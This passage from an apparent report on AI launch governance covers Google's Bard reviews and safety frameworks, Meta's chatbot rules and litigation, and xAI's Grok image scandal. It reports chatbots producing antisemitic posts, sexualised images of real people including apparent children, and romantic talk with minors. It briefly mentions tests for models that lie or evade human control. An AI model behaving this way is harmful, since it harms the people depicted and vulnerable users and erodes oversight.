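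Some Google employees thought the company had tested Bard enough and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Neither article reported that Bard had injured anyone. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic, but that would not justify removing their conclusion before the people in charge could consider it.

### Layers of review and the wish to launch

A large company gives more people the chance to object. Suppose five people must all agree to a launch, and each independently approves 80% of proposals. About 33% of proposals (0.8⁵) would get past all five, compared with 80% at a start-up where one founder with the same standards decides.

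Then suppose a competitor has a sudden success, the chief executive makes launching a priority, and each of the five reviewers becomes willing to approve 95% of proposals. The share that all five approve more than doubles, to about 77%, even though no layer of review has been removed. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers influence one another, which makes the increase larger if they all hear the same message from the company's leaders. Walker gave the council that kind of message when he met with them.

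Google's formal reviews were also weaker than they looked. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for cloud products and products involving sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. In 2020 and 2021, the effective barrier to release was the executives' own reluctance, and little else prevented releases once that ended. During those years, engineers had trouble even getting access to the best models, and some blamed the company's ethical commitments for its slowness.

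Comparing Google before and after ChatGPT is more useful than comparing Google with Character.AI, because Google's size, chief executive and principles stayed roughly the same while its decision about release reversed. The reversal was not necessarily reckless. Once ChatGPT was available to everyone, another chatbot with similar faults added less danger than the first one would have in 2020. Google had also spent the years in between improving LaMDA's accuracy and safety, and it said it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product.

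The comparison with Character.AI has more serious problems. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google because they were unusually keen to launch, so they might have released a chatbot quickly from any company that let them. Their start-up also had no search business to protect, and it needed users and investors in a way that Google did not. Its product encouraged people to form relationships with invented characters, whereas Google presented Bard as a source of information and help. The harm that families alleged against Character.AI may have resulted more from that choice of product than from the absence of reviewers.

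A review team could still have made a difference. Before Bard's release, Gennai's group had recorded the danger that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, which is close to what Garcia later alleged. Google's executives were free to ignore such warnings, but somebody there had the job of recording them, and Character.AI has not identified anyone who had that job when it launched. Character.AI also launched before ChatGPT, so its founders cannot have been responding to the competition that changed minds at Google.

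### DeepMind's bid for independence

The founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had looked for a stronger protection than a review committee. They negotiated with Google for years for a separate legal structure, and considered one that nonprofit groups use, because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The talks failed. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had told staff a month earlier that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

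Google had a reasonable case for refusing to give DeepMind independence. It had paid for the laboratory and covered its heavy losses, and its shareholders could fairly ask what they would get for giving up control. Independence might also have been worth less than the founders hoped, because DeepMind depended on Google's money and computers, much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft's. OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that legal authority is fragile when another company supplies both. DeepMind's independence would probably not have affected Bard either, because Bard drew on LaMDA, which came from other parts of Google.

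In April 2023, a month after Bard's release, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the research unit where Shazeer had worked, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. He gained more influence over Google's main models than he would have had as head of a separate laboratory. But he also became responsible for keeping up with OpenAI, which exposed him to the commercial pressure he had earlier sought protection from.

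### Who approves a Gemini model now

Google publishes its rules for severe risks in the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions, such as by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) named three councils that could approve the company's response when a model came close to such a level: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both at Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later, does not name the councils, and neither does its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to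 level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

| Question | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the response plan when a model nears a critical level? | Bodies "such as" the three councils | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who has to accept the safety argument before release? | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate governance function" |
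| Which releases need this approval? | General availability | All external releases; large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research | All external releases; high-risk internal use if the model could speed up AI research or evade human control |
| Can the response include halting release or development? | Yes, if available safeguards may not be enough | No longer spelled out | No longer spelled out |

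The rules now require approval for more models but are less clear about who gives it. Version 3.1 also added "tracked" levels for dangers that are significant but not severe, and a model that reaches one can be released externally only after the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. On paper, the function has the authority to decide, which is stronger than the advisory role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But a reader of the framework cannot tell whether the function consists of safety specialists, product executives or one person, or whether Pichai can overrule it.

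Google added a one-paragraph section on governance in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company describes its governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member writing in a personal capacity praised the new tracked levels but called the governance section thin. Google does not explain there who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree, which are the main questions raised by the Bard review.

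Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) is more specific. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", and other forums review the applications that Google builds on its models. An AGI Futures Council sits above these forums, with members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors. It advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks. The Launch Review forum may well be the "governance function" in the framework, but Google does not say so there.

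The framework also lets Google rely on what Anthropic calls marginal risk. When judging whether a misuse risk is acceptable, Google may consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI attach special conditions to such reasoning, but Google lists it as one consideration among several and requires no special approval for it.

Google's disclosures about individual models have sometimes come late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Fortune (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise made at an international summit the year before. Google called such accusations "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow when the final version was generally available. Fortune also reported that Kevin Bankston,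 of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the six-page card Google eventually published "meager". As with Bard, Google treated an early version as less than a full release, even though the public could already use it.

Google has since become more forthcoming about test results. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of human control and testing by outsiders. It includes findings Google might have preferred not to publish, including that AI is automating parts of the company's AI research, though people remain involved.

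Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The US government would get access first, and Google would collect testers' comments before a wider release, the Slovenian outlet 24ur reported in *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that capabilities at this level called for a gradual approach. Google's leaders also had reasons of their own for caution, as they had for rushing Bard out to catch a competitor. Pichai had signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump the day before the announcement, and OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before that. If the Launch Review forum works as Google described it in February, it should have approved the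 terms of Argon's release, but Kavukcuoglu's explanation does not show whether the forum proposed them or merely agreed.

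## Meta: chatbot rules in a large company its founder controls

Meta has far more people watching for harm than Character.AI had. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people at Meta worked on safety and security. Many of them moderate users' posts and have no part in launches. Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes. Around the time Meta released companion chatbots in early 2024, senior safety staff objected in writing to some of what the chatbots would do.

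### Who can overrule Zuckerberg

Meta's Class A shares, which investors buy on the stock exchange, carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares, so in 2025 he had about 61% of the votes while owning about 13.5% of the company. Outside investors have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, but the proposals fail because Zuckerberg opposes them.

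Meta's directors can formally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. But shareholders elect the directors, and Zuckerberg has enough votes on his own to elect new ones who would reappoint him. He would not need the staff revolt and Microsoft offer that helped Altman get his job back. He also has more control than Anthropic's founders, who need a majority among themselves and do not choose most of the directors.

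Meta's directors still have legal duties to all shareholders, who can sue them, and the directors can resign in protest. But in a dispute with Zuckerberg over a product, they can do little more than advise him. Fama and Jensen's exception for simple organisations run by their owners does not fit Meta, which is very complex and more than 85% owned by shareholders other than Zuckerberg.

### The chatbot standards

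In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document is more than 200 pages long and defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The standards made it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed a chatbot to generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, Global News reported. They set some limits, such as barring a chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

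Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. A representative called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and the company said those policies prohibited content that sexualises children. According to PC Gamer, Meta did not comment on the rule about race.

Meta did not explain how the error happened. A rule that treats children under 13 differently from older children suggests that somebody thought about where to set the limit, so it is less likely than a stray example to have got into a long document by accident.

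### Many approvals and nobody answerable

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office called it "inexplicable" that the rule on children was ever in them. But there are at least two plausible explanations for how so many people could have approved it.

The first is that each reviewer checked only part of the problem. A lawyer may look for liability, an engineer may ask whether contractors can apply the rules consistently, and a policy specialist may think about how governments will react. Each can assume that someone else has considered whether a chatbot should flirt with a child. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for such collective decisions "the problem of many hands".

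A list of approving departments is weak evidence of a thorough review, because adding reviewers can make each of them less careful. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reviewer with sole responsibility would catch a bad rule 60% of the time. Four equally careful reviewers, working independently, would all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.4⁴). But if each relies on the other three and catches it only 20% of the time, all four will miss it about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Meta would then have four approvals but slightly worse protection than from one careful reviewer, who would miss the rule 40% of the time.

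The other explanation is that reviewers noticed the rule and approved it because they believed Meta's leaders wanted permissive chatbots. Staff messages from 2024 show that some employees had reason to believe this, though no public evidence connects those messages to the rule.

The reported list of approvers does not mention the child safety team, although its members may have counted as public policy staff. Either way, Meta could have made one named person responsible for any rule about minors, with the right to reject it and a duty to explain the decision.

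### What safety staff advised and what Zuckerberg decided

The best evidence of Zuckerberg's own role comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought against Meta in December 2023. Torrez accused the company of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. His office obtained internal emails and messages from Meta, and a court filing that quoted them became public on 26 January 2026. The account in DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) comes from Reuters.

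In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults have romantic relationships with chatbots portraying under-18s, which he did not believe was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such chatbots. Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of Meta's companions, and asked in an email whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for".

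If his colleagues reported his views accurately, Zuckerberg agreed with part of this. According to a message from February 2024, he thought Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. But according to the summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and non-censorship. He also wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

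In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said staff had pushed hard for controls to turn the chatbots off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". The same exchange included a reference to work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The filing cites nothing that Zuckerberg wrote, and the state's lawyers chose which messages to quote. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and pointed out that, even in these documents, Zuckerberg had opposed explicit chatbots for younger users and romantic under-18 characters for adults. Stone's reply fairly answers the broadest version of the allegation, but it does not address the parental controls.

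The evidence about parental controls is indirect, because an employee was reporting what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Zuckerberg may well have made the decision, but managers could have ended the argument by citing him even if he had not, since few employees at a company of Meta's size could ask him. By contrast, when Altman told Murati that a model was exempt from review, she could check with OpenAI's general counsel. If an overstretched superior loses real authority to subordinates, as Aghion and Tirole predicted, some of a powerful founder's authority may pass to the managers who speak in the founder's name.

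Meta may not have fully carried out Zuckerberg's instructions, either. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. If the February message was accurate, Zuckerberg had opposed at least some of this more than a year earlier. Meta disputed the report, which Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* also covered.

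Meta's size seems to have allowed it to employ specialists who recognised the danger early and recorded it, but Zuckerberg's control seems to have left them with no one more powerful to appeal to. Safety staff can also lose such an argument without founder control, as they did when Google launched Bard against two reviewers' advice under Pichai, a hired chief executive.

### How the case stands

In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. This part of the trial was about whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms, not about who had approved its chatbots.

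Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the rest of the case without a jury. On 6 August, he ruled that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health.

Chatbots take up only a few paragraphs of the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Judge Biedscheid noted that Meta had presented evidence of how often teenagers evade its safety tools, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He found that this misuse was to be expected. Meta must prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors.

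| Matter | State's allegation | Internal documents | Court's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff's advice on chatbots | Meta rejected it | Sinha, Davis and Clegg raised objections; other staff asked for parental controls | None on whether Meta rejected it |
| Zuckerberg's role | He drove the rejection | Colleagues' accounts of his views, some restrictive and some permissive | None |
| Sexualised conversations | Meta declined to impose reasonable safeguards | Safety staff warned that companions could have them | Misuse was foreseeable, and Meta must prevent certain conversations |

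Zuckerberg gave a deposition but was no longer a defendant by the time the trial began, according to The Independent's *Undercover investigation of Meta heads to trial in New Mexico*. The ruling therefore establishes what the company must do, but not whether he made the decisions the state attributes to him.

Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, reported that Meta would appeal. The order lasts five years, but an appeal pauses that period if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor because the proposed duties and standards were too vague. Meta must report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if Meta does not comply.

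The two awards total $942 million. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the awards would cost it about six days' profit. The restrictions on its products may matter more to Meta than the money.

Later in August, Meta agreed to a much larger settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, worth up to $17.1 billion according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It resolved claims that Meta had designed addictive apps and illegally collected children's data. Meta denied the allegations, and a judge still had to approve the agreement. The terms reported in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) include time limits for teenagers and an independent auditor with broad access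 to information, but no rules for chatbots. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reports that Meta was ordered in October to pay that sum over Facebook users' privacy. Neither the settlement nor the order is evidence about who approved the chatbots.

Meta changed some of its chatbot rules before the August ruling. In January 2026, shortly before the trial, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, saying it was preparing a new version for them. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) reported in April that the company would let parents see what their children discussed with its AI. Staff had asked for parental controls two years earlier.

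### From human reviewers to automated checks

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Previously, human assessors usually had to approve a new feature before launch. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they do when a project involves new risks or the team asks them to.

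Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new or complex problems. But NPR reported that internal documents showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation as it relied more on automated checks.

An automated check can apply the same rules to every product, and it avoids the career concerns that led Dalton's specialists to soften their conclusions. Human reviewers also gain time for difficult cases if they no longer have to assess thousands of routine changes.

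A system that checks products against written rules enforces bad rules as well as good ones. If Meta had used its 2025 standards for such a check, a chatbot that had romantic conversations with children could have passed. Sinha and Davis objected because they thought a product was wrong, whether or not the rules allowed it. The product team also gains power, because it describes the product to the system and then certifies that the product meets the requirements. A manager who gets credit for launching on time has a conflict of interest in each of these tasks.

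### Who decides about severe risks

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Research and product teams review the risks that remain after safeguards, with help from other specialists where needed. A "leadership team" then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Meta does not name the team's members in the framework or give the board a vote on individual releases.

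If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes described in the framework, Meta promises not to release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. If a model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe and Meta cannot sufficiently reduce the risk, the company promises to stop development. But the leadership team judges whether a model meets either threshold, and the team's members ultimately work for Zuckerberg.

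Meta's 2025 framework would not have applied to the dispute over companion chatbots, just as OpenAI's did not cover the flattery in GPT-4o. When Meta released its model Muse Spark in April 2026, it referred to an updated document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The 2025 framework therefore shows how Meta described its decisions at the time, and the leadership team's role may have changed since.

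## xAI: release decisions under a founder who runs the company

Elon Musk has even more control over xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, than Zuckerberg has over Meta. He founded xAI in March 2023. It bought his social network, X, two years later, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. Between those purchases, xAI released an image-editing tool that X users used to alter photographs of real women and children. X's own safety staff had warned management about such images, and X did not block them for all its users until mid-January 2026.

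### Who could stop a release

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX's Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). Musk is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, according to the prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Only holders of Class B shares can remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman, and he owns most of those shares.

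Three officials who oversee public pension money objected to the structure before the sale. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost's *Letter to SpaceX re* called it more restrictive than Meta's and said it made Musk "essentially" impossible to dismiss without his own consent. As investors, the officials had an interest in getting more votes, but the prospectus supports them on this point. Shareholders will also find it hard to sue the directors on the company's behalf over a harmful release, because those suing must together hold at least 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price.

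xAI's other founders had less protection than Anthropic's. Nothing public suggests that they ever had a collective vote like the one Anthropic's seven founders share. In February 2026, after SpaceX announced the purchase, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving, as Ha (2026) reported in *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*. Some planned to start new ventures, and Musk suggested that the changes would help to organise xAI better. The company lost people who could argue with him, but probably nobody who could have overruled him.

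For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other competitors had dozens, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. A small group of senior leaders also oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced their departures in early December, the month xAI put the image-editing tool on X. X's own safety teams struggled to find out which team at xAI should hear their concerns. xAI's published frameworks do not name the person safety staff report to.

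### "May temporarily fully shut down"

xAI finished its first frontier safety framework in August 2025. In it, xAI (2025) promised to appoint "risk owners", people responsible for reducing particular risks, but did not name them or give them the right to stop a release. It set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophes that the rule was supposed to prevent.

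In a revision dated 30 December, xAI (2025) added audits and reviews before release. It kept a passage allowing it to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks found in testing. The example given was a model whose dangerous hacking skills might help trusted defenders more than attackers.

The current version of the framework took effect on 30 June 2026, after SpaceX's listing. xAI (2026) now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". This is a firmer commitment than before, but xAI has removed the two numbers and does not name who decides what is acceptable. OpenAI's framework at least identifies the chief executive as the person who decides. The governance section of xAI's framework is a single paragraph, in which the company promises internal structures that meet the law's requirements.

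The shutdown rule gives xAI even more discretion. If xAI determines that running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a risk, it "may temporarily fully shut down" that system until it has a more targeted response. Someone has to judge the increase both material and unjustified, and can still choose to leave the system on. Under this rule, Ines at Tarn could prove that the chatbot was recommending dangerous doses and still have no right to have it switched off.

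Some discretion is sensible, because an automatic shutdown could hurt customers who depend on a model for important work. But a company can keep that discretion and still name the person who exercises it. The December version of the clause was also narrower. It applied only when a system made a "catastrophic event" more likely, so it would not have covered the images that users were already making with Grok that week. The June wording refers to any "risk" and would arguably cover them.

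### Two episodes in July 2025

xAI had already used its power to switch Grok off. In July 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company temporarily shut it down. The chief executive of X resigned about 12 hours later. National Law Review took this as a sign that the failure had reached the top of the company, but the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

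Around the same time, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained its instructions, which told the chatbot to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Nobody at xAI seems to have planned the antisemitic posts, which embarrassed the company, but Ani's behaviour was deliberate, and Musk publicly alluded to its sexual nature. This difference matters when judging how quickly Musk corrects mistakes, because he only corrects behaviour he considers wrong.

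### The image-editing tool

xAI had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they labelled Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that precaution, according to two of the Post's sources. Someone who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" a person. Musk was meanwhile promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

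Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that users could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities with the AI tools. In June, a post on X about users getting Grok to undress women in images drew more than 27 million views. Six months later, xAI built the image-editing tool into X and made it free for anyone with an account.

The safeguards included a daily limit for free users, and Musk said Grok would refuse to make anything illegal. X also had a filter for child sexual abuse material, but it worked mainly by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images, so it could miss images that Grok had just made.

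It is less clear what Musk wanted. A source told CNN that he had pushed back inside xAI against guardrails for Grok. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* quotes an insider who said Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on explicit content, but this insider may be CNN's source. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children, told the Post that he often showed her messages asking engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetically blunt. Grok had made degrading pictures of her, and she was fighting him for custody, so she had reasons to blame him. None of these people described an order to launch the editing tool without better safeguards. But together, their accounts make it unlikely that staff who wanted stricter limits expected his support.

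The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Both statements can be true, because a sexualised image need not show nudity, and many of the pictures put people in tiny bikinis.

The company restricted the tool in stages.

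| Date | What X or xAI did | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Added image editing to X, free with daily limits | Edit photographs of real people |
| 4 January 2026 | Threatened people who made illegal content with consequences, including suspension | Use the tool as before |
| 9 January | Limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers | Pay, or use the separate Grok app free |
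| 14 January | Blocked everyone on X from editing real people into revealing clothing | In the US, make such images in the Grok app |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that xAI had limited Grok's image generation to paying users, which critics said only turned the abuse into a source of income. Five days later, xAI announced a broader restriction to stop Grok from making sexualized images of real people, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* reported that the company also said it would block such images in places where they were illegal. Post reporters later found that the American version of the app could still make them.

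California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. Ireland's data protection authority followed in February, and SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that the business had already lost access to some markets because of regulatory action. The final rules vary by country, which suggests that the law influenced them more than the advice of X's safety staff did. The staff had raised concerns before any regulator investigated.

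### The case for leaving it to the founder

Founders usually argue that their extra votes let them pursue a long-term vision without interference from impatient shareholders (Fortune, 2026). Musk and his companies have also made arguments that apply more directly to safety.

One advantage of founder control is speed. In both of its 2025 frameworks, xAI argued that putting Grok on X, where anyone could watch it, was an "accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. Musk said in January that when users trick Grok into doing something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". A founder with firm control can do that without a committee's consent, whereas a manager at Google might have to consult several committees.

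Another advantage of founder control is personal responsibility. According to *Everything You Missed From Elon Musk's Testimony in the OpenAI Trial*, Musk testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI that if his company built robots, "I can make sure that they're safe". If one person makes that promise, everyone knows whom to blame when it fails. By contrast, the public still doesn't know who at OpenAI approved the flattering update to GPT-4o.

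Musk also distrusts restrictions that he regards as political censorship, and has long complained that "woke" AI models hide the truth. One argument for his position is that safety staff can impose their own preferences on millions of people who never chose them, and that users seldom learn what a chatbot has refused to tell others. On this view, a founder who resists the safety staff may be protecting users. But one former employee said that safety was a dead department at xAI, and another said that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship, according to Liberal.gr's *xAI*, which relayed interviews by The Verge.

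### Did one person's control make correction faster?

Having a founder in charge may have helped xAI act quickly in July 2025, when it took Grok offline while the antisemitic posts were still news. The response to the image-editing tool was much slower. X blocked the edits for all its users 16 days after the start of the Centre's count and about seven months after the post that 27 million people saw. OpenAI, which has more layers of management, started to withdraw its GPT-4o update three days after finishing the release.

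The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI could restore an earlier version, while xAI had to teach its system which edits to refuse. But xAI could have switched off image editing while it worked on the filter. The delay mattered because, by the Centre's estimate, Grok was producing an average of roughly 270,000 sexualised images a day.

Musk knew about the images by the later part of the delay, since he was posting about them himself, and he appeared to encourage the people making them. Average daily downloads of Grok rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December, and he boasted that the app had reached first place in one country after another. As with GPT-4o, the evidence of harm arrived together with evidence that users liked the product. Musk's control could shorten the time between his decision and a change to Grok, but if he was slow to decide, nobody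 else at the company could act against his wishes.

Musk is easier to hold responsible in court than inside the company. New Mexico sued him personally, along with xAI, on 1 December 2026. Virginia and Oregon had sued him, xAI and SpaceX the week before, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). In New Mexico's earlier case against Meta, Zuckerberg was no longer a defendant by the time of the trial. SpaceX's directors and outside shareholders have little power to demand an explanation from Musk or penalize him, so that is left to courts, regulators and the app stores that carry Grok. Below Musk, responsibility was so unclear that X's safety staff did not know whom to call.

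Musk's testimony does not support his claim that he is personally in charge of safety. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for its version of a model card. Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) held this against him because his own company issues such documents.

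The exchange is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested, because xAI calls its versions "model cards" and Musk may not have recognised the lawyer's term. His other answer was more damaging. He had argued that OpenAI's pursuit of profit made it unsafe, but *On the stand, Elon Musk can't escape his own tweets* reported that he admitted under questioning that every AI company, including his own, faces this risk. If he is right, xAI needs somebody who can object when its founder is under commercial pressure.

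The complaint about censorship fits the image-editing tool badly. Refusing to undress a stranger protects someone who never agreed to be in the picture, rather than restricting what users can learn, as refusing to discuss a political opinion does. Musk's own standard was that Grok should obey the law of each country, and X's staff were applying that standard, not their own, when they warned that the images might be illegal. Following it in dozens of countries also requires many lawyers and testers, so it is a poor reason to keep the safety team small. Weber described the entrepreneur as immune from experts, and at xAI that immunity extended to advice Musk had good reason to want.

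### After the purchase and the listing

xAI started to recruit more safety staff after the scandal, including people to detect abuse and a manager to deal with law enforcement. In the June prospectus, SpaceX said it was giving its AI business the management and controls that a larger organisation needs, but that many of these steps were "not yet complete". It launched Grok 4.7 in September with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, described as safety upgrades, and it has signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety.

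SpaceX still offers the products that caused the trouble. Its prospectus lists a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. The company says these modes give users more flexibility but warns that they could produce nonconsensual or exploitative imagery.

The purchase has, however, increased the damage that a bad release could do to the company. SpaceX warned that investigations of Grok could shut it out of some markets, and Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that it was unclear whether the warning applied only to xAI or to all of SpaceX. SpaceX needs governments' permission to launch rockets and to sell satellite internet, so executives in those businesses now have a reason to object to a reckless release of Grok. Because they bring in revenue that Musk cares about, they may have more influence with him than the safety team had, although he can overrule them just as easily.

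New Mexico's complaint alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk, that management dismissed or ignored them, and that the company tried to make an updated model more likely to produce such material, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026). No judge has ruled on these claims. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained Meta's internal messages about its chatbots. Similar records from xAI could show who approved the December launch and whether the warnings from X's staff had reached Musk by then.

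## Independent safety officers in other industries and in new AI rules

X's safety staff warned management about sexual images made with AI, but they had no power to keep the image-editing tool off the site. It is unclear whether a veto would have helped, because no AI company is known to have given its safety staff an independent one for long enough to show what difference it makes. Spaceflight, aviation and banking have for decades employed people whose job is to object, with mixed results.

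### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which the joints had flown. NASA officials disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer.

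During the break, a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and four managers approved the launch without the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

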